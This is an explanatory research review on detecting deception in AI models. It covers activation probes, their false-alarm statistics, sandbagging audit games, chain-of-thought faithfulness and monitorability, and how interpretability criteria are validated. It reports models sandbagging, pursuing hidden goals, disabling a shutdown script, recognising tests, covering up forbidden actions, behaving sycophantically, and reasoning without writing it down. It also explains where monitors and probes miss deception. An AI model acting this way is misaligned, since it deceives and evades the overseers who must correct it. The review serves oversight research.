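*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. A model that hides a skill during a test so that its developers will release it is being strategically deceptive. A model that gives the wrong date for a battle because it learned the wrong date is making an error, and one that writes dialogue for a lying character states falsehoods without trying to fool anyone. These cases differ in what the model believes and what it is trying to do, which a false statement alone doesn't reveal.

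In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) choose an easier target than deception. They train probes to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. This target leaves out true statements chosen to mislead and includes some falsehoods that were not meant to deceive.

### How a deception probe works

To train a deception probe, researchers collect honest and deceptive replies, record the model's activations on each, and fit a classifier that tells the two groups apart. One of the simplest kinds, which *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) calls a mass-mean probe, subtracts the average honest activation from the average deceptive one:

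w = μ(deceptive) − μ(honest)

A new reply with activation h gets the score w · h, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) on deceptive replies and (1, 2) on honest ones. Then w = (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1). A reply with activation (2.5, 1) scores 2 × 2.5 − 1 = 4, which is closer to the deceptive average's score of 5 than to the honest average's 0.

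The usual measure of a probe's accuracy is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive reply scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. To use the probe, an overseer also has to choose a threshold score above which it flags a reply, for example the score that only 1% of honest replies exceed.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) ran an influential test of such probes. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), they trained the probes on models told to be honest or deceptive, then tested them on scenarios in which a model deceived without being told to. In one scenario, the model plays a trading bot that receives an illegal tip. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, which gives it a chance to lie. Such scenarios are a better test than more instructed lies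 because overseers worry about deception that nobody asked for.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a probe will catch many lies at a strict threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of AI agents at work:

| What the probe looked for | AUROC | Caught at 2% false alarms | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 0.979 | 56.8% | 18.9% |
| Falsification, concealment or equivocation | 0.943 | 35.9% | Not given |

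The AUROC rises with every honest reply that a lie outranks. A lie that scores higher than 98% of honest replies therefore counts as nearly perfect, but it raises no alarm if the threshold is set at the top 1% of honest replies. The false-alarm rates here are also per turn, and agents take many turns. If false alarms were independent, a 1% rate would give an honest agent about a 40% chance of setting off at least one in 50 turns.

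The activations in this test came from GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, as it processed records of what Gemini agents had done. The probe therefore detected signs of deception in GLM's representation of the records, and had no access to anything Gemini had left out of them.

### When deception is rare

Even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose 1 reply in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. In 10,000 replies, it will flag 0.95 deceptive replies on average, along with 1% of the 9,999 honest ones, or 99.99. The share of alarms that are right is

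0.95 / (0.95 + 99.99) = 0.0094,

or about 1 alarm in 106.

Such a probe could still be a good first filter. A person or a monitor that uses more compute would have to check only about 101 of every 10,000 replies to see 95% of the deceptive ones. But a single alarm would be poor grounds for withdrawing a model.

For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000. A researcher would need to see no false alarms in about 30,000 independent honest replies to be 95% confident that a probe's rate was below that. A threshold strict enough to reach this rate would probably miss more lies, as the fall from 56.8% to 18.9% suggests.

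### Why labels are hard to get

These calculations require knowing which replies are deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can label with confidence, and give three reasons.

A model's false answer may be a reflex rather than an attempt to deceive. For example, developers can train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. The model probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything, much as an opossum can play dead without having a view about what its predator thinks. To tell whether a model is trying to deceive, researchers have to vary the situation and see whether its behaviour depends on what the other person seems to believe.

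The model may also be role-playing. In one example from MASK, an honesty test, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must reassure the President after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer included stage directions about its posture and steady voice, which suggests that it was writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. They have the same concern about the insider trading scenario, where the model is assigned the role of a trading bot. If they are right, a probe that does well on this scenario may be detecting role-play.

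Finally, instructions may change what a model believes. Researchers often label a reply as a lie because the model says something different elsewhere. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise. By contrast, Gemini almost always dropped its MASK characters when told it could stop role-playing. A Gemini model that says it is Qwen may therefore be sincere, even though this contradicts what Gemini normally says.

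Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by labeling examples as deceptive only when the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. But a probe trained on these examples might learn to detect the stated intention, and any silent deception, which the written reasoning doesn't reveal, would be labeled "honest". The probe's score would therefore be weak evidence of how well it detects silent deception, the kind for which an overseer most needs a probe.

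Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet test whether probes trained on simple lies will detect strategic deception. They don't predict that the probes will fail. They also note that a detector could be perfect on strategic deception and still miss reflexive lies, if the two have little in common inside the model. In that case, a low score on today's examples would be misleading too.

### More varied lies

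A probe trained on one kind of lie can be tested on others. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes three of the kinds of lie in Liars' Bench, a 2025 dataset from Kretschmar and colleagues. A model may deny knowing something when the user has stated a harmful purpose, choose a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions, or claim the opposite of its established description of itself.

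Variety doesn't remove the labelling problem. Smith and colleagues tried an earlier version of the test with harmful purposes on Gemma 3, a small Google model. The model often gave a wrong answer and then told the user that it had done so deliberately, so it's unclear whether those responses should be labelled deceptive.

Different types of deception may also need different probes. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single general probe improved the AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. They chose those probes after seeing the results, so the second figure is an upper bound. They recommend that organisations decide which types of deception they fear and train probes for them. This is sensible for known threats, but an overseer facing an unfamiliar type wouldn't know which probe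 to choose.

A probe's performance seems to depend heavily on its training data. In Natarajan and colleagues' experiments, the choice of instructions used to produce honest and deceptive examples accounted for 70.6% of the variation in probe performance. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on falsehoods told in character, and it also treats training data as the main difference between the probes.

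Hollinsworth and colleagues responded by collecting far more data. Their training set has 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, and half of the transcripts contain a falsehood. Nearly all of the falsehoods contradict something earlier in the conversation, so they can be labelled from the text alone. Using an AI model to check the labels, the researchers estimated an error rate of 0.74%. They also tried probes that combine information from many layers and words.

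They then tested the probes on agents told to pursue a secret task alongside their official one. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best AI monitors that read only the agents' actions. The gains are small, but the probes take far less compute to run. More training data improved detection on all three models tested, which is some evidence that broader training data helps in new situations. The comparison left out monitors that also read the agents' reasoning.

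In one test, a probe detected lies that no reader could have identified from the transcripts. Two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal. The denial was a lie for one model, which researchers had trained to have the goal, and true for the other. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but the probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995. Using a threshold set on familiar data, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. An earlier study by Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective in this setting.

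So a probe can detect more than suspicious wording, and training it on visible falsehoods can help it detect invisible ones. This is the best evidence that success on known cases extends to others. But the researchers knew which goal to ask about. An auditor who didn't could try 1,000 possible goals. At a 3% false-alarm rate, she would get about 30 false alarms, a manageable list, but it would contain nothing else if the real goal wasn't among the 1,000.

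### Games about deliberate underperformance

If a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, its developers could release it with too few safeguards. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could identify such models. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. The other team had to identify which models were doing so, using deception probes among other methods.

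The investigators classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged the other three models as underperforming. In a second phase, with more methods available, they classified two correctly, which is still below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

Probes did better than methods that used only the models' outputs. They correctly indicated deception in one of the underperforming models across many tests. But they also raised false alarms, and the investigators found the results hard to calibrate and to trust. The game had only five models and one team of investigators, so it can't give a reliable detection rate. It does show how much harder it is to detect deception when another team has prepared the models to be difficult, which a score on a fixed set of examples doesn't measure.

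### Readable reasoning and faithful reasoning

The other criterion concerns the reasoning that many language models write before they answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) see this text as an unusual chance to notice when a model intends to misbehave, but one that might disappear if developers change how they build models.

A model's reasoning can be easy to follow without stating what drove its answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) proposes that developers report these two properties separately. It would score readability from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), regardless of whether the reasoning is correct or faithful. Reasoning that scores a 4 could still be a justification for an answer the model had already reached.

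To test faithfulness, researchers often add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user favours option B. When the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether it mentions the hint in its reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so looking thorough did not make reasoning more likely to be faithful.

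Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate also depended on the kind of hint, averaging 53.9% for hints about the answer a user favoured. Young also reports that three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little.

Whether an overseer can see the model's reasoning or only its final answer also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that the final answer left out the hint in 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning had mentioned the hint's influence. In 11.8% of all cases where a hint had changed the answer, neither the reasoning nor the final answer mentioned it.

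*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) criticizes the hint test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might prompt a model to reconsider option B and find a good argument for it, and that argument might then settle the answer. However, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found cases of models justifying biased answers without disclosing the bias, even on ordinary prompts with no artificial hints.

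Failing to mention a hint is also different from hiding a plan. In a study of logic puzzles that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. An average of the two rates would misrepresent both. Chen and colleagues' result is more worrying for oversight, because models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. An overseer should therefore give more weight to tests that resemble the misconduct she fears than to a general faithfulness score.

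### Thinking that models don't write down

Readable and faithful reasoning helps overseers only if it includes the important thinking. The UK AI Security Institute measured how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without writing out the steps. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in the study itself, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected.

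Developers report the same trend. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor it through its reasoning. Google describes the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon as legible and informative, but harder to monitor than that of past models. Gemini is only one model, but its reasoning stayed readable while becoming less useful for oversight.

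In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. The paper found that models that predict text better also reason better without written steps, as do models with some newer designs. Other parts of training can give a model more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability.

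If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, the case for probes gets stronger, because probes don't depend on what a model writes. But probes also become harder to validate, because researchers lose written reasoning as one of their best sources of labels. Davies and Bearman suggest measuring the benefit of written reasoning by comparing a monitor that reads it with one that sees only the model's actions. If the two perform equally well, the written reasoning is no longer helping, even if it scores high on readability.

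### From known cases to unknown ones

A detector's score on known cases estimates how well it will do on more cases of the same kinds. How precisely we can estimate its performance on new kinds of deception depends on the number of kinds it has been tested on, which is much smaller than the number of examples. Suppose researchers trained a probe on 27 of Hollinsworth and colleagues' 28 kinds of transcript, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every kind. Even if it succeeded all 28 times, they could not rule out, at 95% confidence, that it would fail on 10% of new kinds. This calculation also assumes that the new kinds resemble a random draw from the same source, which might not be true of lies that a capable model developed for its own purposes.

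An alarm is easier to interpret than no alarm, because an overseer can investigate an alarm by other means. How much the lack of an alarm should reassure her depends on whether the probe's catch rate in testing holds for the replies she is monitoring. In the earlier example, 1 reply in 10,000 was deceptive. If the probe catches 95% of lies, the chance that an unflagged reply is deceptive falls to about 1 in 198,000. If it catches only 20% of an unfamiliar kind, and all the deceptive replies are of that kind, the chance is about 1 in 12,400, hardly lower than before she used the probe. In both cases, the overseer would see a probe with an excellent test score and no alarm.

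## How should an interpretability criterion be chosen and tested?

People overseeing an AI can't test every interpretability tool on the hidden defects and lies they worry about, so they need an easier way to predict whether a tool will help. Researchers disagree about what that should be. Some want to judge every method by its results on practical tasks. Others expect a deep understanding of neural networks to become useful later, in ways that today's tasks can't measure.

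### Judging methods by tasks

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies how neural networks work internally, once aimed to reverse-engineer them completely. In December 2025, the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* replaced that aim with a different way of choosing research. A project starts from a goal, called a North Star, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. Because the models that matter most don't exist yet, researchers then pick a proxy task they can measure on current models. The task is good enough if success on it would convince them that they had moved closer to the goal.

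The team argues for this approach mainly from its own work on SAEs. For much of 2024, it judged SAE designs by how well they rebuilt activations at a given sparsity. Perfect reconstruction would have been valuable but seemed unrealistic, and nobody knew what SAEs could do better if the error were merely reduced. The team learned more by trying SAEs on tasks such as detecting harmful requests, and doubts it could have decided to cut back SAE research without those results.

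Its best example of success comes from Anthropic, where the misbehaviour rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had dropped to 0% on existing alignment tests because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team took a direction linked to being tested and subtracted it from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better, despite the work that had gone into them.

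The 8% is hard to interpret because changing a model's activations might itself cause misbehaviour. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. Choosing a direction was also difficult. Several directions completely stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not make it attempt blackmail, so a score based on what the model wrote could not distinguish them from the one that changed its behaviour. Picking the direction that produced the most misbehaviour would have biased the rate the researchers wanted to measure.

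The team also recommends trying the simplest method first. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning and inferred that it was probably confused by conflicting instructions. When they added an instruction that allowing shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied, so they did not use any white-box tools. Reading a model's written reasoning will work less often if models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

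### How a proxy task can mislead

Optimizing a measure can break its link to the goal, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways their measure could diverge from the goal, and to test on different data.

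This advice is sensible, but it gives a researcher no way to detect when a proxy has stopped working. A direct check would compare success on the proxy with success on the goal, but she can't measure success on the goal if it concerns future models. She can instead build several proxy tasks in different ways and see whether they rank methods similarly. If the rankings differ, at least some of the tasks are poor guides to the goal, though similar rankings don't rule out a flaw that all the tasks share.

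The tasks with the clearest answers may also be the least realistic. Google DeepMind recommends auditing games, but says that purpose-built models are artificial enough to have odd quirks that won't generalize. It asks for a more convincing case before starting projects that rely on such models.

### Understanding without an immediate use

In the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter objects that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity. The commenter argues that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements.

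Newton and Darwin are weak evidence because they were chosen for having succeeded, which leaves out the curious people whose work led nowhere. But the objection is right that judging methods by tasks has a real drawback. White-box methods take more effort than prompting, so one that needs ten years of development could do worse than prompting every year and be abandoned before it is ready.

Success on a task can also come without much understanding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoders (NLAs) helped agents discover a model's hidden motive, but nobody can trace a particular claim in an NLA's output to a specific part of the activation. This may not matter to an auditor, but a scientist who wants to know how the model works has learned less than they might infer from the success rate.

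Google DeepMind answers that researchers can test understanding too, by making predictions that could fail. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls its refusals, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests. The team prefers such predictions about behaviour to claims that a latent seems to represent a certain concept. It also aims to give researchers about two weeks to explore freely before they look for a task that could validate what they found.

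Two weeks may be too short, since a project supervised by Lindsey began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and spent a month or two without a clear goal. The researchers eventually found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent its usual assistant character. They could then run tests, such as whether strengthening that direction would make the model resist jailbreaks. Google DeepMind concedes that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had started with proxy tasks. The two teams agree on eventually validating findings with a task, and differ mainly on how early the task should guide the work.

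### The renewed case for reverse-engineering

Some researchers have become more optimistic about understanding whole networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, argues that the field misread the main evidence for the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. One famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it responded to a V shape common to both, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but Cammarata finds that 99% to 100% of them are with later improvements to the network's design and no change in its size or training data.

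If he is right, researchers can study neurons directly instead of training SAEs to untangle them. Readable neurons would meet an interpretability criterion, but auditors would still have to test whether reading them helps. Goodfire's evidence from language models, which *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises, doesn't settle that question either. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations increased the models' prediction loss by only 2.9%, and automated explanations of neurons predicted their behaviour. These results measure sparsity and label quality, and Heap and colleagues' experiments with SAEs showed that label scores can be similar for trained and randomised networks.

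The original case for reverse-engineering included a benefit that today's tasks can't measure. testingthewaters quotes a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who hoped reverse-engineering might help people anticipate safety problems in powerful models that did not exist yet. Researchers could test this by publishing predictions about the next model's faults before its release, based on the current model's internals, while a second group made predictions from the current model's behaviour alone. If the predictions based on internals were no better over several releases, that would count against the hope.

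### Taking sceptical claims one at a time

Potts warns against dismissing interpretability as a whole, since many researchers once mocked neural networks too. That comparison leaves out the mocked ideas that did fail. His more useful suggestion is to judge each sceptical claim separately.

Potts disagrees with some sceptics' claim that neural networks are too complex to explain. Biologists study living things despite their complexity, Potts argues, and neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. This is a good reason to try to explain them, although people design the training process and not the mechanisms it produces.

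Potts disagrees with others who claim that interpretability has not improved AI models. He cites Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2013 used a new attribution method to find a record-setting image classifier. He also cites research on induction heads (parts of a network that help it continue repeated patterns), which led to better designs for some language models. His definition of interpretability includes informal analysis of how networks behave.

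He largely accepts the claim that interpretability has not yet made AI safer. In 2025, GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People noticed this from its behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, analysis of the model's internals did not help anyone foresee the problem or fix it.

Potts counts informal analysis as interpretability when it leads to better models, but not when it explains sycophancy. Excluding it in both cases would weaken his reply about improvements, while including it in both would add at least one safety success. Anyone testing whether "interpretability" helps therefore needs to specify which methods count before looking at the results.

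### Where looking inside has the best chance

Sycophancy was also a hard test for interpretability, which is least likely to beat other methods when a behaviour is easy to observe. If developers can easily provoke and recognise a behaviour, they can collect examples of it and use them to train the model to stop or to train a classifier to detect it, both of which ordinary machine learning does very well.

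Interpretability is more likely to help when developers cannot get the examples they need. Suppose all X-rays of pneumonia patients came from one hospital and all other X-rays came from another. No test on those X-rays could show whether a classifier had learned to recognise pneumonia or the hospital, but examining its internals might. A similar problem arises when models can recognise tests, because it is hard to write a test that a capable model will keep mistaking for real use.

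Researchers supervised by members of the DeepMind team studied a harder version of the X-ray problem, in which all the training data contained a misleading cue. They had to stop a model from learning the cue without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by removing, during training, the parts of the activations that corresponded to unwanted concepts.

The heuristic helps researchers choose tasks, but a behaviour that is hard to observe is also hard to label, so they may struggle to show that a white-box tool works on it.

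### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from full reverse-engineering, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). The team used to aim mainly for a complete account of how networks work, built by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new ways of describing how models think.

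Lindsey gives several reasons. The first is a worry that reading models' outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" at the time or what in its situation influenced it. Finally, the team wants to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour in new situations.

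These reasons fit the heuristic because they concern thoughts and future behaviour that nobody can directly observe. They explain why Anthropic needs better white-box tools but don't show that it has them. Lindsey therefore wants to evaluate and improve such tools as well as deploy them. The change also adds little independent support for Google DeepMind's position, because DeepMind's leading example came from Lindsey's team.

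### Designing a validation study

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether auditing tools that make more accurate claims about a model also help auditors more. This would test the predictive validity of accuracy as a criterion.

The laboratory should first name the task and the user. "AI agents search for a hidden behaviour in a language model, with a fixed budget" is specific enough. The result would apply to those agents. Human auditors would need a separate study, because in Hong and Roth's experiment AI judges greatly overestimated how much explanations helped people.

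The baselines should include the best methods an auditor could use without the tools, such as sending the model many varied prompts or having a stronger model read its transcripts. Each baseline should get the same resources as the tools, including those used to build the tools. Without this comparison, a high correlation between accuracy and benefit could lead the laboratory to recommend the best of the 20 tools even if none of them beats the baselines.

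One team should plant the defects without telling the auditors or the people who tune the tools what they are. Some of the models should have no planted defect, and auditors should lose points for reporting defects that don't exist. The planting team should also vary its methods, because success in AuditBench depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and hidden each behaviour.

The main result should be how many defects the auditors find, how many they report wrongly and how long they take. The laboratory can also ask them which tools they liked, as long as it doesn't use the answers as a measure of how much the tools helped.

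Finally, the laboratory should decide how to score accuracy before it sees any results. If it tried seven independent scores, none of them related to usefulness, the chance that at least one would appear significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%.

### How many methods are enough?

Whether a correlation is statistically significant depends on the number of methods, n. At the usual 5% level, it must exceed

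r = t / √(n − 2 + t²),

where t is a standard value that depends on n. For 5 methods t is 3.18, so the correlation must exceed 3.18 / √(3 + 10.1), or 0.88. The last column of the table shows how often a study would find a significant correlation if the true one were 0.5, which would make the criterion moderately useful.

| Methods compared | Correlation needed | Chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 |
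|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 13% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 33% |
| 20 | 0.44 | 64% |
| 29 | 0.37 | 80% |

A study of five methods would miss this moderately useful criterion about seven times in eight. Any significant correlation it did find would be at least 0.88, which would greatly exaggerate the criterion's value. Most experiments on explanations have compared fewer than ten methods, so they could rarely validate a criterion, and their failure to find a link is weak evidence against one. Even AuditBench, with 12 tools besides plain chat, would have needed a correlation of 0.58 to be significant.

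These figures assume that the laboratory measures each tool's benefit perfectly. Suppose instead that 20 tools have true success rates around 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and that agents make 100 independent attempts with each. Chance adds noise that also has a standard deviation of 5 points, because √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05. Half of the variance in the measured rates is then noise, which shrinks a true correlation of 0.5 to about 0.5 × √0.5 = 0.35, less than the 0.44 needed. With 400 attempts per tool, the expected correlation rises to about 0.45, and the study has roughly an even chance of success. That takes 8,000 attempts in total, which is feasible for AI agents but not for human auditors.

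Testing many versions of one tool takes less work than testing many unrelated tools. Wang and colleagues could detect a correlation of about 0.3 between label scores and steering because they trained 90 SAEs. But their result applies to choosing between SAEs, and the same criterion may not help in choosing between an SAE and a tool that writes prompts. Versions that share a design also tend to succeed or fail together, so 90 of them provide less information than 90 unrelated tools would.

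A criterion can also stop working once developers optimize for it, as reconstruction did later in the training of Bazzani and Mossing's NLAs. The laboratory should therefore include some tools it has trained to score well on accuracy. If these don't help auditors more, accuracy might still be reasonable for choosing between existing tools but would be a poor target for building new ones.

### Starting from a map of goals

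Another way to choose criteria is to map which goals depend on which properties, as *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* does. This requires no experiment, so developers can do it before they build any tools. The map can include goals that a trial of auditors would leave out, such as a loan applicant's right to know the reasons for a decision. It can also reveal practical requirements, such as access to the model's activations. An outside auditor without that access can't use a tool that needs it, even if the tool works well in the laboratory, and a study that gave everyone access would not reveal this problem.

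Trials can also overlook a necessary property if every method tested has enough of it, as may have happened with faithfulness in the comparisons of heat maps. Someone who had mapped the dependencies would at least know to include a few methods that lacked it.

But an arrow on a map doesn't show how large an effect is, or whether it stops above some threshold. The arrow may even have the wrong sign. An expert could reasonably have drawn an arrow from seeing a model's weights to catching its mistakes, yet in the first apartment experiment, people who saw the weights corrected the model's largest error less. Discussion among experts would not reliably have revealed that. A laboratory that can run only one trial could use a map to choose which arrow to test, starting with one that developers already rely on when they choose tools.
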